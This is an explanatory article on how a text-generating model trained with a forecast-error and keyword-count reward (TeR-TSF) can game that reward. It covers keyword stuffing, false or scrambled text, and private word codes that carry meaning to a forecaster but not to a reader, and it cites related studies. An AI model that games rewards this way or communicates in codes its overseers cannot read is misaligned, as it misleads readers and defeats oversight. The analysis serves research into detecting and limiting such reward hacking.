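# Rewarding generated text for lower prediction error and keyword coverage: how optimisation exploits the reward, and how to detect and limit it

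## The reward, the task it was built for and the terms needed

Time series forecasting uses a quantity's past values to predict its future values, such as the unemployment rate over the next six months or the price of gasoline over the next twelve weeks. Most forecasting models take only numbers as input. Multimodal forecasting models also take text, such as news reports or official bulletins, because it may contain information about events that do not yet show in the numbers.

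In some of these systems, a language model writes the text. One way to train it is with a reward, a number that a program computes for each text and that training is meant to increase. The reward here is a weighted sum of two scores. One rises as the forecasting model's error falls, and the other rises with the number of words from a fixed list that appear in the text. Neither score measures whether the text is true or whether a person could follow it, so in principle training can raise the reward without improving the text, or even while making it worse.

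*Text Reinforcement for Multimodal Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduces TeR-TSF, a system based on this reward. Its two parts are a generator (the language model that writes the text) and a forecaster (the model that predicts future values from the text and past data).

### The task

The whole design is a response to a problem with an earlier dataset. That dataset, *Time-MMD* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), pairs numerical series from nine domains with text from matching dates. The Energy series is the weekly price of gasoline, and the Health series is the weekly proportion of influenza patients. The text comes partly from report series that the researchers picked by hand, such as the weekly influenza report of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and partly from web searches on two or three keywords per series. A language model then filtered and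 summarised all the text, and identified relevant content in about 84% of the reports but only 17% of the search results.

Few texts survive the filter. Su and colleagues use eight domains, leaving out Security, and count 354 texts for 1,479 weeks of Energy data and 141 texts for 11,102 days of Environment data. Many stretches of history therefore have no text, and some of the existing text has little to do with the series it accompanies. To address this, they have a language model rewrite the existing text, or write new text where there is none.

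The generator is Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its prompt contains the past values to four decimal places, summary statistics such as the mean and variance, facts such as the sampling frequency, the original text if any exists, and an instruction. The forecaster takes the past values and the generated text. It encodes the values with PatchTST, a standard neural network for time series, averages the vectors of the text's words into one, combines the two and outputs the forecast. For a weekly series, it uses 96 weeks of history to forecast the next 12, 24 or 36 weeks.

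### One round of training

Training alternates between the two models. A round goes like this:

1. For each stretch of past data, the generator writes k candidate texts. Su and colleagues set k to 2.
2. The forecaster makes one forecast per candidate, from the same past values each time.
3. A scoring program compares each forecast with what actually happened, counts the listed keywords in each text, and combines the two results into the reward.
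4. The candidate with the highest reward becomes the preferred text and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected text. (With k = 2 there are no others.)
5. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a method for training on pairs of texts of which one is marked better, adjusts the generator.
6. The forecaster trains again, on the past values and the winning texts. This updated forecaster supplies the errors for the next round.

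Su and colleagues run four such rounds. On the Energy data, more rounds or more candidates made the forecasts worse. The "future" values in step 3 are historical records, so the scoring program can use them during training, but neither model is given them at test time.

No person judges a text at any point in this loop, which Su and colleagues count as an advantage because it saves the cost of annotation. The forecaster that scores the generator's texts also changes during the loop, because by the end of step 6 it has trained on the generator's texts.

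### The two scores and their sum

The prediction-error reward, r1, is the negative mean squared error (MSE) of the forecast:

r1 = −(1/H) · Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

H is the number of future steps, yᵢ the true value at step i and ŷᵢ the forecast. A perfect forecast gets a reward of 0, and any other forecast gets a negative reward. Su and colleagues wanted this term because they saw no direct way to grade a text's contribution to a forecast. The link between a text and a time series is too implicit for anyone to write the correct text and train the generator to copy it. Forecast error grades the text indirectly and needs no labels beyond the data itself.

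The keyword score, r2, is a count:

r2 = (number of listed keywords in the text) / |K|

K is a list of words that the designers draw up in advance (published examples include "peak", "fluctuation" and "seasonality"), and |K| is its length. r2 was meant to keep the generator to the vocabulary of the field and its texts interpretable to people. Su and colleagues also expected it to encourage readable explanations of how the series behaves. Their formula sums over the words w in a collection W, which the paper never defines. If W contains each distinct word once, r2 cannot exceed 1, but if it contains every word of the text, including repeats, r2 is limited only by the length of the text.

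The full reward is r = w1 · r1 + w2 · r2, where the weights w1 and w2 set how much forecast error one keyword can offset. The paper gives neither the weights nor the length of the keyword list.

In an invented example, the series is the gasoline price, rescaled as in the paper to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast covers four weeks. The generator writes, "Gasoline prices show an upward trend after the winter peak, with little fluctuation." With this text the forecaster predicts 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and the true values are 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.1. The errors are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. Their squares add up to 0.72, and dividing by four gives an MSE of 0.18, so r1 = −0.18. Half of the MSE comes from the third week, because squaring gives large errors more weight. The keyword list is trend, peak, trough, fluctuation, seasonality, volatility, cycle, rise, decline and stable.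 Three of the ten appear, each once, so r2 = 0.3 on either reading of W. With both weights at 1, the reward is −0.18 + 0.3 = 0.12.

None of these numbers depends on whether prices peaked in winter. If prices had bottomed out in winter, the same sentence with the same forecast would still have earned 0.12.

### From a score to a changed generator

Reinforcement learning has its own word for the generator, the policy. Given an input x, the policy assigns every possible text y a probability π(y|x), and policy optimisation means changing the model's weights so that texts with a high reward become more probable. Designers usually add a restraint, so that what training maximises is

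average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is the generator before reward training. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the texts that the trained generator π writes. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained one concentrates on texts that the reference would seldom have produced. If training confined the generator to a set of texts that together made up 1% of the reference's output, with their relative frequencies unchanged, the divergence would be log 100, or about 4.6. The divergence measures only distance from the reference, not quality, since a text that is improbable under the reference can be unusually good or gibberish.

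The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for drifting from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the exact solution to this trade-off, in which the ideal policy multiplies each text's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose the gasoline text, with its reward of 0.12, is compared with a text whose reward is −0.05. At β = 0.1, the gap of 0.17 would multiply the odds of the first text against the second by e^1.7, about 5.5. Halving β would raise that factor to about 30.

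Nobody can compute the rescaling over all possible texts, but in a comparison between two texts for the same input it cancels out. DPO rests on that cancellation. With y⁺ for the preferred text and y⁻ for the rejected one, the standard loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

L = −E log σ( β log (π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log (π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) )

where E is the average over all pairs and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the policy equals the reference, both ratios are 1, and the loss is log 2. Each update then favours the preferred text over the rejected one, relative to the reference, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the current policy ranks the wrong way round.

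In Rafailov and colleagues' own work, the labels came from human preferences. TeR-TSF derives them from r, which is used only to decide which of two texts gets the plus sign, so a reward difference of 0.001 produces the same pair as a difference of 1.

The loss that Su and colleagues print has the two rewards in place of DPO's log-ratios, and it omits the policy probabilities and the minus sign. As written, it could not train the generator, because the rewards are fixed by the time of the update and the expression does not contain the generator's weights. Their settings, a β of 0.1 and a "sigmoid" preference loss, are those of ordinary DPO, so they presumably ran the standard version and misprinted the loss.

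The main alternative for a reward of this kind is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a language model on mathematics problems. GRPO also has the model write several outputs for one input, but it uses all of them. It gives each output an "advantage", which is the difference between its reward and the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, and a KL term in the loss again penalises drift. For example, if four gasoline texts have rewards of 0.12, 0.02, −0.05 and −0.09, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.08, so the advantages are roughly 1.5, 0.25, −0.6 and −1.1.

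GRPO keeps the middle-scoring texts that best-against-worst pairing discards, along with some information about how far apart the scores are. But the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when the rewards in a group are close together, their standard deviation is small, so dividing by it makes the advantages larger. A trivial difference in reward can then affect training as much as a meaningful one. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, compared with TeR-TSF's two.

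Both methods compare a text only with other texts for the same input. Even if a series is so erratic that every forecast of it is bad, some text still scores better than the others, and the generator still learns from that difference.

### What the system achieved

Su and colleagues compare five set-ups on the test portion of Time-MMD, which is the last fifth of each series. The figures are averages over eight domains.

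| Input to the forecaster | Average test MSE |
|---|---|
| Past values only | 0.771 |
| Past values and the original text | 0.768 |
| Past values and text from the untrained generator | 0.953 |
| Past values and text from a generator trained on r1 | 0.689 |
| Past values and text from a generator trained on r1 and r2 | 0.631 |

The original text hardly lowers the average error. It reduces error in four domains and increases it in the other four; in Agriculture the MSE rises from 0.441 to 0.571. Rewriting the text without reward training clearly raises the average error, although about four fifths of the rise over the original text comes from one domain, Climate, where the error goes from 1.782 to 2.972. Training on r1 brings the average error below its level with the original text. With both scores in the reward, it is about 18% below that level.

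Adding the keyword score, the last step in the table, lowered the error further in all eight domains, even though the score contains no information about the forecast. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to more precise and apt language. They may be right, but no experiment in the paper separates this explanation from others.

A lower error is also weaker evidence about the text than it appears. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantics or Structure?* that replacing the text with other text changed the average error of three other Time-MMD forecasters by less than 0.5%. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Does Text Actually Help?* a "text collapse" in two of the same three, where the text branch gives nearly the same output regardless of the text's content. Neither group tested TeR-TSF.

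### The true goal and the proxy

The true goal, as Su and colleagues describe it, is accurate text that is "semantically coherent and temporally aligned" with the data, that people can read and interpret, and that helps the forecast. The reward r is a proxy reward, a computable score that training optimises in place of the true goal.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective as r* and the proxy as r̃, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. They describe reward hacking as optimisation that moves probability towards outputs that score highly on r̃ while r* gets worse. They link it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or programs optimise it.

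*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Its example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, although the second does more of the task. The reward in TeR-TSF is similarly incomplete, since it depends on forecast error and vocabulary but not on the text's accuracy or readability. The definition covers nearly every proxy, however. When all randomised policies are allowed, the only exceptions are trivial: one of the rewards is constant, or the two rank every policy identically. A hackable proxy may still be usable if training never reaches the bad policies.

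*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines both "proxy" and "reward hacking" more strictly. A score counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking has occurred only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This excludes cases such as a score that was the opposite of the goal from the start, and it gives a builder something to test. For a text generator, the natural base policy is the reference policy. The definition is a little narrow here, because it would not count a generator as hacking if it learned to insert listed words without helping or harming the reader. In the broader everyday sense, which suits this reward better, reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true goal or that harm it.

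To find out whether TeR-TSF hacks its reward in either sense, someone would have to compare texts from before and after training, checking whether their statements match the data and whether people can read them easily. The paper doesn't make this comparison. Its two metrics, MSE and mean absolute error, both measure forecast error. It also includes a plot of how the vocabulary shifted towards words like "trend" and "seasonality", and two worked cases with the time-related phrases highlighted. Su and colleagues describe the result as "high-quality, readable text", but they didn't measure truth or readability, so their results don't show whether four rounds of training made the texts more or less truthful than Qwen3's untrained drafts.

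## How text can lower the prediction error without being accurate or readable

The prediction-error reward, r1, depends on a text only through the forecast that one particular model makes from it. A false text gets a higher reward than a true one if it moves the forecast closer to the outcome. Designers who use r1 hope that the texts that most improve the model's forecast will also be the most informative to a person. That may often be the case, but the formula doesn't require it.

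How far text can lower the prediction error without being accurate or readable depends on how the forecaster uses it. The published equations for TeR-TSF are detailed enough to work this out.

### Word order has no effect on the reward

TeR-TSF's forecaster splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one in a table. Su and colleagues take the table from the language model Llama-3.1 8B. They leave out that model's later layers, which would adjust each word's vector to the words around it, so "rose" has the same vector in every sentence. The forecaster then averages the n vectors,

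e = (1/n) · Σ eᵢ

and uses the average to query the past values:

z = CrossAttention(e, S, S)

Here S is the encoded series. Cross-attention compares e with each part of S, weights each part by how well it matches e, and returns the weighted sum z. A final network then computes the forecast from z. The text enters this calculation only as e.

A sum is the same in any order. Rearranging the tokens therefore leaves e unchanged, and with it z, the forecast and r1. The keyword score stays the same too, because it counts words wherever they stand. Take "Prices fell in March and rose in June" and "Prices rose in March and fell in June". They consist of the same tokens and make opposite claims, and they earn the same reward. So does "Prices June in and March rose in fell". (Shuffling can make a small difference in practice, because a tokeniser may treat the first word of a text differently from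 the same word after a space.)

Two candidates for the same input will rarely be exact rearrangements of each other. But word order never contributes to the difference in their rewards, even though in English it determines which event came first and what caused what.

Averaging also weakens the effect of any single word. In a text of 100 tokens, inserting "not" moves e 1/101 of the way towards the vector for "not". The forecaster could learn to be highly sensitive to that small shift, but its output would be the same wherever "not" appeared. Repeating the whole text does not change r1.

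The reward thus never favours a grammatical sentence over the same words in scrambled order. If TeR-TSF's texts are fluent, that is because Qwen3-1.7B could write fluent English before reward training and four rounds of training didn't undo it. The reward may even favour dropping words such as "the" and "of", since this gives the remaining words more weight in the average. Whether that would improve a forecast depends on the forecaster, and nobody has measured it in TeR-TSF.

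Some forecasters can take word order into account. In Feng, Shan and colleagues' *KairosAgent* (2026), a language model describes the expected shape of a series, a text encoder processes the description in context, and the forecaster can attend to each encoded token separately. Shuffling the description could therefore change the forecast. But the reward is still the negative of the forecaster's loss, so it too measures the description's effect on a model.

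### Text that works on a model and not on a reader

Even a forecaster that is sensitive to word order may predict better with text that no person would find helpful. The best measurements of this come from prompt optimisation, in which a program searches for an instruction that makes a language model perform better on a task. The program scores each instruction by the model's task performance, which, like r1, depends on the text only through another model's output.

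In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to write prompts of two or five tokens for language models whose weights stayed fixed. On seven text classification datasets, the five-token prompts reached an average accuracy of 75.8%, compared with 68.6% for hand-written ones. Many of the best prompts were gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", which was used to change the sentiment of a review.

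When Deng and colleagues restricted the network to fluent prompts in the same experiment, their perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model) fell from about 254,000 to 82. But the rewritten reviews kept much less of the original content, with a score of 52.4 instead of 72.1, and overall performance dropped. So in this setting the reward pushed the prompts away from ordinary English. The gibberish prompts also kept much of their effect when the researchers gave them to other models, which suggests that they relied on features the models share.

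These models were small by later standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters in the rewriting task. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fluent prompts that have nothing to do with the task can help newer models. A language model wrote candidate prompts about tone, ritual or persona, a filter rejected any with vocabulary from the task, and the search kept those that gave the highest accuracy. With Qwen3.5-27B, these prompts reached an average accuracy of 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for PromptWizard, a method that optimises relevant prompts, and 60.1% for the best of seven standard prompts. With the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, the irrelevant prompts did slightly worse than the best standard one, at 42.7% against 43.8%.

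They also tried near-gibberish prompts, with only enough English to set the answer format. On difficult science questions, the 27-billion-parameter model got 55.2% right with gibberish, 54.4% with fluent irrelevant prompts and 41.1% with the best standard prompt. The small model did worse with gibberish than with the best standard prompt. With the standard prompts, the larger model scored only 47–83% on grade-school arithmetic, which is low for a model of that size, so some of the large gains may come from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning.

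The fluent prompts are the more worrying result for someone judging generated text, because they would pass a readability check. They also mostly worked badly on other models. A prompt that gave 89.7% on arithmetic with the model OLMo-3-7B gave 37.8% with Qwen3.5-0.8B, below the 53.2% from Qwen's own irrelevant prompt. This differs from what Deng and colleagues found with older models, so it is unclear how much of its effect text tuned to one forecaster would keep on another.

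*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) treats it as an open question whether machine-optimised prompts are uninterpretable or only look that way. The answer matters less for a forecasting system, because a reader who wants to know why prices should rise won't decode the text first. TeR-TSF's texts are also unlikely to become as strange as those a free search over five tokens can produce, because the generator starts from ordinary English and DPO keeps it close to that starting point.

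### How a private code can form

In prompt optimisation, the model that receives the text usually stays fixed. But TeR-TSF's forecaster retrains in every round on the winning texts, which the scoring program picks using the true future values. This combination can produce a private code, in which a word signals something to the forecaster that it doesn't mean to a reader.

In an invented example, a series has one future value to predict. The difference between this value and the usual forecast follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The generator's texts are interchangeable except that a random half contain "notable" and the other half contain "marked". By an accident of earlier training, the forecaster predicts 0.01 above the usual forecast when the text contains "notable" and 0.01 below it when the text contains "marked".

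1. The generator writes two texts for each stretch of past data. In half of the pairs, one text has "notable" and the other "marked".
2. In those pairs, the "notable" text wins whenever the value comes out high, and the "marked" text wins whenever it comes out low. A nudge of 0.01 is enough, because only the ranking counts.
3. In the other pairs, both texts have the same word, which matches the outcome half of the time. Over all the winners, the word therefore matches the outcome 75% of the time, although the generator had no knowledge of the outcome when it wrote either text.
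4. The forecaster retrains on the winners. In that data "notable" really does go with high values, so the forecaster learns to go about 0.40 higher for "notable" and 0.40 lower for "marked".
5. The next round selects winners with this stronger reaction in place, and the pattern persists.

On the winning texts, the mean squared error drops from 1 to about 0.84. At test time, the generator writes one text and nobody knows the outcome, so the choice of word is random again. The forecaster still shifts its forecast by 0.40, so the error rises to about 1.16.

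Choosing one text out of k can convey at most log₂ k bits of information about the future. TeR-TSF uses k = 2, so the limit is one bit, equivalent to one answer to a yes-or-no question. In the example, only about 0.19 bits get through, because half of the pairs offer no choice between the words.

One bit can still lower the error in the example from 1 to about 0.36, if the winning text always reveals whether the value will be high or low. Over 12 weeks with unrelated errors, one bit could cut the average error by only about 5%, but forecast errors in neighbouring weeks often go in the same direction, so a hint of "high" or "low" can reduce the average more. The limit also applies only to the selection in one round. By the second round, the generator has trained on earlier winners for the same stretches of data and may have memorised something about the outcomes.

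The code can also work at test time. The generator has the past values in its prompt, and DPO trains it to write whatever text tends to win the preference comparisons. If some pattern in those values makes a rise more likely, the generator can learn to write "notable" when that pattern appears. The word then gives the forecaster real information about the future values, which lowers the test error. A human reader learns nothing from "notable" or takes it to mean something else.

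Reward training lowered TeR-TSF's average error on the test data. A hint that is missing at test time can't explain that improvement, but a code that carries the generator's own forecast could explain part of it, and so could better text.

Both versions are risks inferred from the training procedure, and no one has measured either in TeR-TSF. The effects may be small because the system runs only four rounds, real texts differ in many words at once, and one word's vector makes up a small part of the average. Energy forecasts got worse with extra candidates or rounds, which is consistent with the forecaster coming to rely on a hint that later disappears. Su and colleagues instead say that more candidates produce more low-quality texts and overly extreme pairs, and that more rounds lead to overfitting. Selection on random error could also explain the results, and their experiments don't separate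 these causes. KairosAgent avoids the retraining in step 4 because its forecaster is frozen while the language model trains on the reward.

### What joint training has done to language elsewhere

The closest measurements come from translation. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had one model translate French into English and a second translate that English into German. Both models had already learned to translate from ordinary examples, and the researchers then trained them together on image captions. The first model's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence, with no term for the quality of the English. The second model trained on whatever English the first produced.

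They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training on the captions | BLEU of the English | BLEU of the German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models | 12.38 | 24.51 |

About three quarters of the gain in German came from training the second model alone. Training the first model as well raised the German score by another 2.1 points but lowered the English score by 14.8.

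Some of the English had turned into a code of the kind described above. In one run, the first model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development examples where the reference had "child". No training example linked the two words, so the models must have learned this meaning while training together. One message read "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second model translated it into a correct German sentence about a child sitting on a rock. The jointly trained model did worst on small grammatical words. Where the English reference contained "to", the model produced it only 22% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that content words matter most for getting the message across, so the models don't need to get the other words right.

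*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with a different training method. The German score rose by 11.3 points while the English score fell by 10.2, and invented words such as "cfighting" appeared. With the first model frozen, the German score rose by only 5.3 points, so here more than half of the improvement accompanied changes in the English.

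A text can score well and still be written in fluent English. When Lee and colleagues also rewarded the first model for fluent English, the German improved further, to about 27, and the English recovered to between 21 and 25, depending on the data behind the fluency score. The word swaps became rarer but did not stop, so a fluent text could still use a word in a sense no reader would guess.

The translation games also put more pressure on the text to carry information than TeR-TSF does. The second model learned about the French sentence only from the English message, whereas TeR-TSF's forecaster also has the past values. The first model had the whole French sentence to convey, but TeR-TSF's generator doesn't have the future values and can only predict them.

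A second group of studies looks at explanations. In rationalisation, a generator selects a small part of a text and a predictor classifies the text from that part alone. The two are trained together for accuracy, and the selected part serves as the explanation of the prediction. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested what a predictor can learn when the selection is meaningless. Their generator selected a random 10% of each beer review, and the predictor used this to classify whether the reviewer liked the aroma. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. The selections contained little real evidence, since a predictor trained on whole reviews classified only about 58% of them correctly.

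The 95% did not carry over to new reviews, so much of it was overfitting. The researchers' larger argument is that when the generator then trains on the predictor's accuracy, it starts to select whatever pattern the predictor has picked up. A pattern unrelated to the label in the original data can then become related to it in the selected data, as "notable" did among the winning texts. In an example the researchers chose for its clarity, the whole explanation for a positive review was a full stop.

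*Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) describes earlier work in which punctuation also served as a code. The generator received a label predicted by another classifier, and it came to include a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones. This resembles the version of the private code that still works at test time, because the generator had a predicted label to pass on and used a mark that means nothing to a reader.

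### Text that gives the answer without a reason

Text in plain language can also help a predictor without explaining anything. Researchers who study explanations call this label leakage. Suppose a model answers a question and writes an explanation, and researchers grade the explanation by whether it helps a second model, the simulator, predict the answer. An explanation that only states the answer gets the highest score.

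*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimated how often people's own explanations give the answer away. From the explanation alone, the simulator could predict the answer about 85% of the time on CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time on e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The study does not treat leakage as a fault, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. Its remedy is to sort explanations into those that leak the answer and those that don't, measure in each group how much the explanation improves the simulator's accuracy, and average the two results:

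LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

LAS₀ is the improvement from explanations that don't leak, and LAS₁ is the improvement from those that do. Leaking explanations count for half of the score, however common they are. *RORA* (2024) found that existing scores remain highly sensitive to leakage, and that explanations that only restate or paraphrase the answer can score higher than human-written ones.

The prediction-error reward has no such adjustment. "Prices will rise for the next twelve weeks" earns the same r1 whether or not the generator has a reason for it, provided the forecast comes out the same. If words like "refinery" and "strike" push the forecast up and prices do rise, a text about a refinery strike that never happened wins the comparison. Stating a forecast is not cheating in itself, because the generator has no access to the answer at test time, and a correct forecast is useful to a reader.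 But r1 gives the reader no grounds for trusting the reasons that come with the forecast.

### What an averaged error hides

The points above assume that forecast error is a sound measure of the forecast, but r1 reduces a whole forecast to one average. Over 12 weeks, a forecast that is exact in 11 weeks and off by 2 in the other has an MSE of 4/12, or 0.333. A forecast that is off by 0.577 every week has the same MSE. The texts behind the two forecasts therefore earn the same r1, although the difference would matter a great deal to someone planning for a peak in flu cases.

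More generally, if the MSE over H steps is m, a single error can be as large as √(mH). Su and colleagues report an average MSE of 0.251 for the Environment data, where the longest forecasts cover 192 days. A 192-day forecast with that MSE could be exact on every day but one and miss that day by almost seven standard deviations. Such a forecast is surely not typical, but it would be consistent with the reported average. Their second metric, mean absolute error, does differ between the two 12-week forecasts above (0.167 and 0.577), but it is lower for the one with the large miss.

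Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, reports a robotics case in which training failed completely despite a low average error. A simulated humanoid was learning to lift one leg, and the training program made the task harder whenever the tracking error, averaged over joints and time, was below 0.25 radians. The hip of the lifting leg missed its target by 59 degrees (about 1.03 radians), and the foot stayed on the ground. The logged average was only 0.06–0.07 radians because the other joints and the rest of the movement were close to their targets, so the program raised the difficulty at all seven checks.

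Averaging can hide a miss, and it can also favour the less informative text. Suppose the true values are 0 in every week except week 7, when there is a spike of 2. One text describes the series as stable, the forecaster predicts 0 throughout, and the MSE is 0.333. The other text warns of a spike, and the forecaster predicts the right height but puts it in week 8. The forecast is wrong by 2 in both weeks, so the MSE is 0.667. The first text gets the higher reward, although the warning would have been more useful to a reader. If this happens often, DPO trains the generator to leave out events whose timing the forecaster can't get exactly right.

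At least one recent forecasting reward allows for small timing errors. *Learning Agentic Time Series Forecasting via Trajectory Distillation and Memory-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that scores peaks and troughs separately from squared error and counts a predicted peak as a hit if it falls within two steps of a real one.

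## How text can raise the keyword score without saying anything true

The keyword score, r2, uses only the text and the keyword list, not the past or future values of the series. A text that scores 0.5 for one gasoline series therefore scores 0.5 for every other series with the same keyword list, whether prices rise, fall or stay flat. The prediction-error reward, r1, does depend on the data, since a text can score well on it only if the forecast is close to the true values.

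No neural network stands between the text and this score, so most of its weaknesses follow directly from the formula.

### A listed word counts however the text uses it

The examples below use an invented list of 20 keywords: trend, peak, trough, fluctuation, seasonality, volatility, cycle, rise, decline, stable, spike, drop, growth, pattern, shift, average, range, momentum, rebound and plateau. Each word is worth 1/20, or 0.05.

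The sentence "The price shows a peak and strong seasonality" contains two listed words and earns 0.1. "The price shows no peak and no seasonality" also earns 0.1, although at most one of the two sentences can be true. A question ("Was there a peak?") or a remark about some other series would earn as much per listed word.

An accurate report can have a keyword score of 0. If the price of gasoline has not moved for three months, "The price stayed at 3.10 dollars for all twelve weeks" is true and easy to read, but it contains none of the listed keywords. The writer could add "stable" or "plateau", but most of the keywords describe movement, so a truthful text about a flat series can score highly only by mentioning movements that did not happen and saying that they didn't.

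r2 requires only that the text mention the keywords, so a long string of denials could satisfy it without false claims. But ordinary market reports probably contain many more sentences that report a peak than sentences that rule one out. For a language model trained on them, the easiest fluent way to include the word is therefore to claim that there was a peak. This is a guess about how the generator behaves, and nobody has checked it in TeR-TSF.

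The score also can't favour the correct trend over the wrong one. This list contains both "rise" and "decline", as a fair list presumably must, so a text needs both words for full marks. "Prices show a rise followed by a decline" scores higher than "Prices show a steady rise", even when prices only rose.

All three published keywords ("peak", "fluctuation" and "seasonality") describe the shape of a series, which the forecaster can already get from the past values. Words for outside events, such as "refinery" or "strike", don't raise the keyword score unless the designers list them, even though news of such events was a main reason for adding text to the forecast. Su and colleagues plot the vocabulary of the original and generated texts in four domains, find two separate clusters in each, and conclude that the generator has replaced irrelevant words with useful ones. A generator that had dropped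 the news and inserted listed words could produce the same plot. The plot also has no points for the untrained generator, so it doesn't show how much of the shift came from the reward and how much from having Qwen3 rewrite the text.

The matching rule can also influence the style. If the program matches exact words, "prices peaked in March" earns nothing and "prices reached a peak in March" earns 0.05, which favours nouns over verbs. If it matches strings of letters, "enterprise" counts as "rise" and "unstable" counts as "stable". Reducing every word to its dictionary form before matching avoids most of these accidents, but it doesn't stop denials or false claims from scoring.

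### Whether repeats count

The published formula does not specify whether a repeated keyword counts again. In their introduction, Su and colleagues describe the score as the "occurrence density" of keywords, which suggests that every occurrence counts. But where they define the score, they write that the formula "checks the presence" of keywords, which suggests that each word counts once. The scoring function in the public code repository they name should show which is correct. Anyone who reimplements the reward from the paper alone has to choose between the two versions, which can be exploited in different ways.

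If each listed word counts once, a text that contains all 20 reaches the maximum score of 1, and further keywords add nothing. Gains also shrink before that point if the words are picked at random. With one randomly picked listed word per sentence, ten sentences cover about 8 different words on average, for a score of 0.40, and twenty sentences cover about 13, for 0.64.

If every occurrence counts, ten such sentences score 0.5, twenty score 1, and the score keeps rising at that rate. The hundredth "peak" adds as much as the first "trough", so varying the keywords makes no difference. This version of r2 divides by the length of the list, not the length of the text, so "density" is the wrong word for it. On either reading, adding sentences never lowers the score and often raises it.

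The table applies both readings to a series that stayed flat for twelve weeks.

| Text | True? | r2 if each word counts once | r2 if every occurrence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The price stayed at 3.10 dollars for all twelve weeks." | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| "The price had no peak, no trough and no seasonality." | Yes | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "The price had a peak, a trough and strong seasonality." | No | 0.15 | 0.15 |
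| "Despite some fluctuation and volatility, the trend follows a stable pattern, with a rise to a peak and a decline to a trough in each cycle." | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The word "peak" 100 times | Makes no claim | 0.05 | 5.00 |
| The bare list | Makes no claim | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The bare list five times | Makes no claim | 1.00 | 5.00 |

A bare list of the keywords gets the highest keyword score if each word counts once, and repeating them scores higher if every occurrence counts. Neither is the main concern in TeR-TSF, because training can only reinforce text that the generator has written, and a fluent model like Qwen3 will seldom write a bare list when it produces two candidates per input. Someone reading a few outputs would also spot such a list immediately.

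The generator is more likely to produce the fourth text, because stock phrases of this kind are common in the reports it learned from. The text is grammatical, sounds like a market report and scores 0.5, half of the maximum, in 26 words. It is also vague enough to seem to describe many series that do move. Because r2 ignores the data, the generator could add this sentence to every text and get the same score each time, unless the designers vary the keyword list, for instance by dropping part of it at random.

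### A summariser that learned to fill in a frame

The closest precedent for this kind of reward is in news summarisation. Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, trained a model to summarise articles without showing it any human-written summaries. Their reward also combined a keyword score with a second score, and it worked as follows:

1. A program picks the 15 words that are most characteristic of an article, meaning frequent in it but rare in other articles, and blanks out every occurrence of them.
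2. The summariser, which starts out as the small language model GPT-2, writes a summary within a word limit.
3. A second model reads the summary and the blanked-out article, and guesses the missing words. The share of blanks it fills correctly is the raw coverage.
4. The program subtracts the share that the same model fills correctly with no summary at all. The result is the coverage score.
5. A third model, a language model trained further on news, measures how probable the wording of the summary is. The program rescales this to a fluency score that usually lies between 0 and 1.
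6. The reward is 5 × coverage + 1 × fluency.

Laban and colleagues included the fluency score because the program never blanks out punctuation, pronouns or words like "the". Training on coverage alone would not reward a summariser for using them.

This is a better keyword score than r2 in two ways. The keywords come from the article, so no single text can score well on every input. And the summary doesn't have to contain a keyword to get credit for it, as long as it helps the second model to guess it. Human-written summaries of about 46 words had a coverage score of 0.392, compared with 0.315 for the first 46 words of the article, even though the opening consists of the article's own wording. (At 24 words the opening did slightly better than the human summaries, with 0.203 against 0.191.)

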